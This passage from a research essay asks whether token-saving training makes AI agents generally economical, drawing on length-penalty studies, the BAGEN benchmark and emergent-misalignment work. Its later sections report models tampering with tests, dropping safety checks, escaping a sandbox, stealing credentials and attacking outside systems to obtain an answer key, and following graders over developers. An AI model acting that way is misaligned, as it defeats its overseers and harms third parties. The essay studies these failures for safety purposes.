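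Other developers combine a length penalty with a cap. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) trained each of its effort modes with its own length penalty and maximum context. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the effort setting determines a budget, and a run that exhausts it ends without any reward for correctness. A linear penalty also favours shorter solutions among those that are equally correct. The finished model kept improving on software tasks up to an effort setting of 512, where it solved 41%, so the penalty had not taught it to stop short of useful work.

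Penalizing tool use can discourage useful calls. *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026), which penalizes a small model for outside queries, notes that a correct but heavily penalized run can score below its group's average, and training then discourages it. *CARE-PO* (2026) measures calls against an estimate of how many each task needs, so one extra call counts as a third of the budget on a task that needs three and a tenth on a task that needs ten. It multiplies the value of the result by an efficiency factor instead of subtracting a penalty, so a failed run can never outscore a successful one. It also fixes the estimates before training, so the standard doesn't tighten as the agent learns to use fewer calls.

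Raising the effort setting can still bring little improvement. *GameASG-Bench* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash on building 47 pieces of game software at three levels of effort. Going from low to high effort raised average reasoning from 37,699 tokens to 138,232 and the number of complete successes from 7 to 19. Maximum effort used 37% more tokens than high effort and produced 18 complete successes, although it passed slightly more of the individual checks. This resembles saturation, but the user requested the extra reasoning by choosing maximum effort, whereas an allowance would only permit it.

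## Whether economy learned in training becomes a general disposition

Developers can't set a cap or penalty for every resource an agent might use. An agent that has learned to write less might still make needless purchases, run programs it doesn't need or ask for access it won't use. Whether training it to use fewer tokens helps with any of this depends on how generally it learned to economize.

### Three things a model might have learned

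Suppose a developer trains an agent to use fewer tokens, and its answers get shorter. The agent may have learned a limit rule, which is to stay within whatever allowance it has. It may have learned a token-saving habit, which is to stop when more tokens wouldn't help enough to justify using them, but this habit wouldn't extend to other resources. Or it may have learned a general aversion to using more of any resource than it needs. The table shows how the agent would behave in each case if conditions changed after training.

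| Change | Limit rule | Token-saving habit | General aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No token limit | Uses many more tokens | Stops as early as before | Stops as early as before |
| Tool calls are free and unlimited | Makes calls freely | Makes calls freely, especially if they save tokens | Makes only the calls it needs |
| Success matters far more | Still fills its allowance | Spends more tokens, even for tiny gains | Spends more only if the result clearly improves |

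Telling a habit of saving tokens from a general aversion to using resources requires changing the resource or the stakes. Lifting the token limit isn't enough, because the agent would be expected to give short answers in either case.

Most of the reasoning models in the truncation experiments kept writing shorter answers after the cap was removed, which a rule about stated limits can't explain alone. L1 and LACONIC also kept some control over length in subjects outside their training, though the resource was still tokens. A rule about limits fits the agents of Lamb and colleagues better, since their use generally followed the allowance in the prompt. A model could also learn a mixture, such as a terse style of reasoning plus a rule about stated limits.

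The effect of stakes is harder to test than the table suggests. In nearly all this training, a correct answer earns a reward of 1 on every problem, so the model isn't trained on cases where success matters more. If a user says that a medical calculation is critical, the model's response depends on how it learned elsewhere to interpret those words.

### Prices as teachers

The best argument for a per-token penalty is that it affects every decision to continue. The ideal rule is to stop when another token would raise the chance of success by less than the penalty. That rule is the same on every problem, although the best length differs. A model that learns it has learned when to stop, which is much closer to restraint than learning to write a fixed 2,000 tokens.

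Unlike a cap, a price also gives a training signal on problems the model has already mastered, where most of the waste is.

Developers often weaken this signal to prevent the collapses that per-token penalties can cause. *FrogNano* (2026) describes a small coding agent that can use $N$ tokens without penalty in each successful run. If it writes more, its reward falls by $\alpha \ln(n/N)$, where $n is the total number of tokens it wrote. The agent therefore has no incentive to save tokens within the allowance. Beyond it, the penalty for one more token is $\alpha/n$, which is half as large at 20,000 tokens as at 10,000. The argument for penalties therefore applies fully only to a penalty that starts with the first token and does not shrink as the agent writes more.

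Even with a token penalty of that kind, a model learns only one trade-off between saving tokens and succeeding at the task. It may then stop too early on a medical calculation and too late on a casual question. Training with several trade-offs, as DeepSeek does with its effort settings, helps, but the user then has to choose the right one.

A token penalty also penalizes no other resource, so the ideal agent would replace a long chain of reasoning with 20 searches if requesting them took fewer tokens. Step limits produced this kind of substitution in Lamb and colleagues' agents.

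The most serious objection is that a model might learn to use more resources whenever the gain exceeds the penalty, without any aversion to using them as such. In the two-task example, the agent used more resources for tiny improvements once success became valuable enough. If such an agent stops believing that token use is penalized, it has no reason to save tokens.

A well-known study of people, *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), followed ten private day-care centres in Haifa where parents sometimes came late to collect their children. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres began to fine parents 10 shekels (under $3) for arriving ten or more minutes late. Late pick-ups at those centres rose from an average of 8.0 a week to 16.4 while the fine was in force, and to 18.7 in the four weeks after it ended. At the other four centres they fell from 10.0 to 8.3. The economists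 suggest that parents learned that nothing worse than a fine would happen, or came to see lateness as a service they could buy. In *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005), lateness again rose under the fine and rose further once it ended. The comparison with AI is loose, because token prices usually reduce use while they are in force, and because the parents already had a reason to be punctual that the fine could displace. Gneezy and Rustichini also expect that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness.

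### Caps as teachers

A cap might teach economy through repetition. Every run that earns reward under a tight cap is short, and each update makes the choices in those runs more likely, including the choice to stop. After thousands of updates, brevity could become the model's default style, even if the model never weighs whether more work is worth the tokens or believes that anyone is counting them. The habit would then persist after the cap was lifted or the stakes were raised, whereas an agent that economises only because of a penalty on token use could change its behaviour at once.

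Answers stay shorter after truncation training, which supports this argument. *Just Enough Thinking* disputes this interpretation of Hou and colleagues' staged caps. It finds that their models struggle with budgets of 2,048 tokens or less, and infers that the savings come from truncation rather than learned adaptation. But Hou and colleagues also measured shorter answers with more than 32,000 tokens available, and truncation at test time can't explain those. Poor results on a tight budget show only that many of the answers are still too long for it.

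The objection to caps is that the reward doesn't favour shorter answers below the limit, so any habit of brevity must come from the starting model or the details of training. For example, GRPO's averaging over tokens gives short correct answers extra weight. A developer who removed that averaging to correct a bias, as Lamb and colleagues did, would also remove some of the pressure to be brief, even if the cap stayed the same.

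Liu, Dong and colleagues defend truncation by arguing that the training algorithm matters more than the length penalty. This argument is less reassuring about dispositions, because a developer who changes the algorithm for some other reason could remove the model's habit of economy without noticing.

A model can also learn to be terse without learning to judge what a task needs. The habit that saves tokens on easy problems can make it stop too soon on hard ones, and shorter reasoning has no obvious connection to making fewer purchases or requesting less computing power.

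Government budgets are a human comparison for caps, because money an agency doesn't spend by the end of the year often expires. Liebman and Mahoney (2017), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, found that US federal agencies spent 4.9 times as much on contracts in the last week of the financial year as in an average week before it. Information-technology projects that began at the year's end had substantially lower quality ratings. The Department of Justice, which could carry unused money over to later technology projects, did not show the same rush in its technology spending. Carrying funds over gives savings a later use, much as sharing a token cap across several problems does. However, officials may spend partly to protect next year's budget, and a reasoning model has no such budget to protect.

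### Tests that change the resource

A direct test would train a model to save tokens, then measure its tool calls, spending, computing power or permission requests in a setting that penalizes none of them. The reverse test would train it to save calls or money, then count its tokens. No published experiment of either kind has turned up, though one may exist.

The separate agents that Lamb and colleagues trained on steps, calls and tokens would suit such a test. Someone could give the token-trained agent and the agent trained only on success the same tasks, with no limits, and compare how many calls each makes. If the token-trained agent made fewer calls without failing more often, some of its economy would have transferred.

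*One Policy, Any Budget* comes closest to measuring a second resource. It trains search agents on budgets for search calls, and they use fewer tokens in total than the methods it compares them with. This doesn't necessarily reflect a general aversion to waste, because each search requires the agent to write a query and process the results, so an agent that searches less will normally use fewer tokens anyway.

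The opposite test has a similar problem. *FrogNano* counts the tokens in both reasoning and tool calls toward its length penalty, but not the text that the tools return. If its agent made fewer calls after training, the penalty could have caused that directly. A clean test has to penalize reasoning tokens alone, or use a second resource that takes almost no tokens to consume. Money is a good candidate, since an order for 1,000 items is hardly longer than an order for one.

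Skills carry over between kinds of task under a length penalty. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a training run that included no search or browsing tasks until the 83% mark. The model's BrowseComp score still rose from 50.1 to 57.9 between the 27% and 83% marks, while it trained on other work such as mathematics and software. This makes it more plausible that a way of working could transfer too, but the score measures correct answers, not how many resources the model used to reach them.

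To avoid wasting a new resource, an agent also has to recognise the waste. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five models could predict how much more of a resource they would need. The models first worked through each task without a budget constraint. The researchers then replayed every run turn by turn and asked the same model either to estimate a range for how much more it would need or to declare the task impossible. The resource was tokens in three of the settings, and money, time and storage space in the fourth, a simulated warehouse business.

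The table shows how often the ranges contained the true cost in the warehouse and in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes.

| Model | Sokoban, tokens (%) | Warehouse, money, time and space (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46.4 | 35.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.1 | 17.3 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 36.0 | 24.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 10.8 | 17.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.8 | 50.2 |

Gemini was the worst of the five models at predicting tokens but the best at the warehouse task. The tasks differed as well as the resources, so the reversal can't be attributed solely to the difference between tokens and money. Still, it suggests that a model that judges its token needs well may misjudge what it needs to buy.

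In all four settings, every model underestimated the resources it still needed more often than it overestimated them. In runs that ended in failure, the models usually still predicted success after using 60% of the budget. Stopping a run whenever the model labeled its task impossible would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, but would have lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

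Training on worked examples raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy at judging whether a task was still feasible from 25.5% to about 90%. Even after further reinforcement learning, its predicted cost ranges contained the true cost only 47% of the time. These figures measure how well the model judges feasibility and cost, not whether it is inclined to economize. An agent that recognizes a task as hopeless may still continue if nothing rewards it for stopping.

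### When narrow training spreads

Research on misbehaviour shows that training a model on one narrow task can change how it acts much more widely. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further on a small set of examples) to write code with security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, extended this work at OpenAI. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Then they fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set of answers and asked it 44 other questions. Every set of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, and the correct sets did not. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the model trained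 on bad car advice suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme.

Reinforcement learning had the same effect. When Wang and colleagues rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers in a single subject, its misalignment spread to other subjects. They point out that a reward is one number per answer, which carries much less information than a set of example answers, so the broader misalignment must be easy for the model to find.

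They also found a likely reason, a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that they call a toxic persona. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Narrow training seems to have brought out a character that the model had learned from its earlier training data.

Thrift could spread in the same way if models have a similar pattern for a frugal character. Good traits can apparently spread too, since Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Joshi and colleagues in which training on some true facts made a model more truthful about unrelated ones. But many kinds of character give short answers, so a model trained to be brief might become frugal, or it might become curt, lazy or impatient. A lazy model would skip useful work as well as waste.

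A general habit of economy might also be fragile. Training on about 200 harmless examples was enough to remove the misalignment that training on insecure code had caused. If economy were as easy to undo, later training on long and careful answers could erase it.

The effect of training also depends on the starting model, which supports the objection to caps. In the reinforcement-learning experiments, a version of o3-mini without safety training became much more misaligned than the ordinary version. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity before narrow fine-tuning to predict how it would score on particular questions afterward. Two models might therefore learn different things from the same token cap.

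*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the reasons for the spread are still in dispute, and that measured rates of misalignment change with the judge or threshold used to score the same answers. Its benchmark pairs each kind of harmful training with a matched harmless version. A study of thrift would likewise need a matched run with no length penalty. Without one, a fall in tool calls after training to use fewer tokens might just reflect more practice or a general loss of ability.

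### Saving only where someone is counting

Length penalties more closely resemble reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit its reward on ordinary tasks. Wang and colleagues studied a version of o3-mini that had learned during reinforcement learning to tamper with the tests that checked its code. By the end it cheated about 80% of the time, while a version with a stricter checker almost never did. Both scored 0% on the main test of misalignment, but the cheating model became more deceptive about tools it lacked and more willing to remove safety checks that blocked its objective.

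One scenario gave the model a chance to drop safety checks while making a system more efficient. A general aversion to using resources could similarly push a model toward skipping checks on its own work or reports to a supervisor, since both use resources. General thrift is useful only if the model can distinguish oversight from waste.

In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, a larger experiment at Anthropic, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 environments they knew it could cheat in. In simulated security tests, the trained model broke out of its enclosure, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. The version they started from never made unauthorised attacks. Yet the trained model appeared aligned in tests where there was no clear grader or where misbehaviour would not earn a high score.

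This is the closest evidence on permissions, and it shows a model acquiring access it had no right to because that access raised its score. Penalizing token use would do little to prevent this and could even encourage it, since stealing an answer may take fewer tokens than working it out.

Economy that depends on a grader could also fail because a model might save tokens only where it believes its score depends on them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that could detect this. Two copies of a model are trained on invented documents. One copy learns that the grader prefers a certain feature and that the model's developer prefers the opposite, and the other copy learns the reverse. If the copy taught that the grader prefers the feature then shows it more than the other copy does, the model is following the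 grader.

In a training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, first on harmless matters of coding style and then on honesty. On one style question, the gap between the two copies was 33 percentage points for the open model gpt-oss-120b and 86 for a version that had been through reward-hacking training. A second reward-hacking model, based on Kimi K2.5, changed far less.

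The same method would work for token use. One copy of the model would learn that graders reward short answers while the developer wants full ones, and the other would learn that graders reward full answers while the developer wants short ones. If a model trained with a per-token penalty wrote briefly only when it believed graders wanted brevity, it would stop economizing once that belief changed. Running the same test on a model trained under a cap would show whether repetition produces a habit that depends less on what the model believes graders want.
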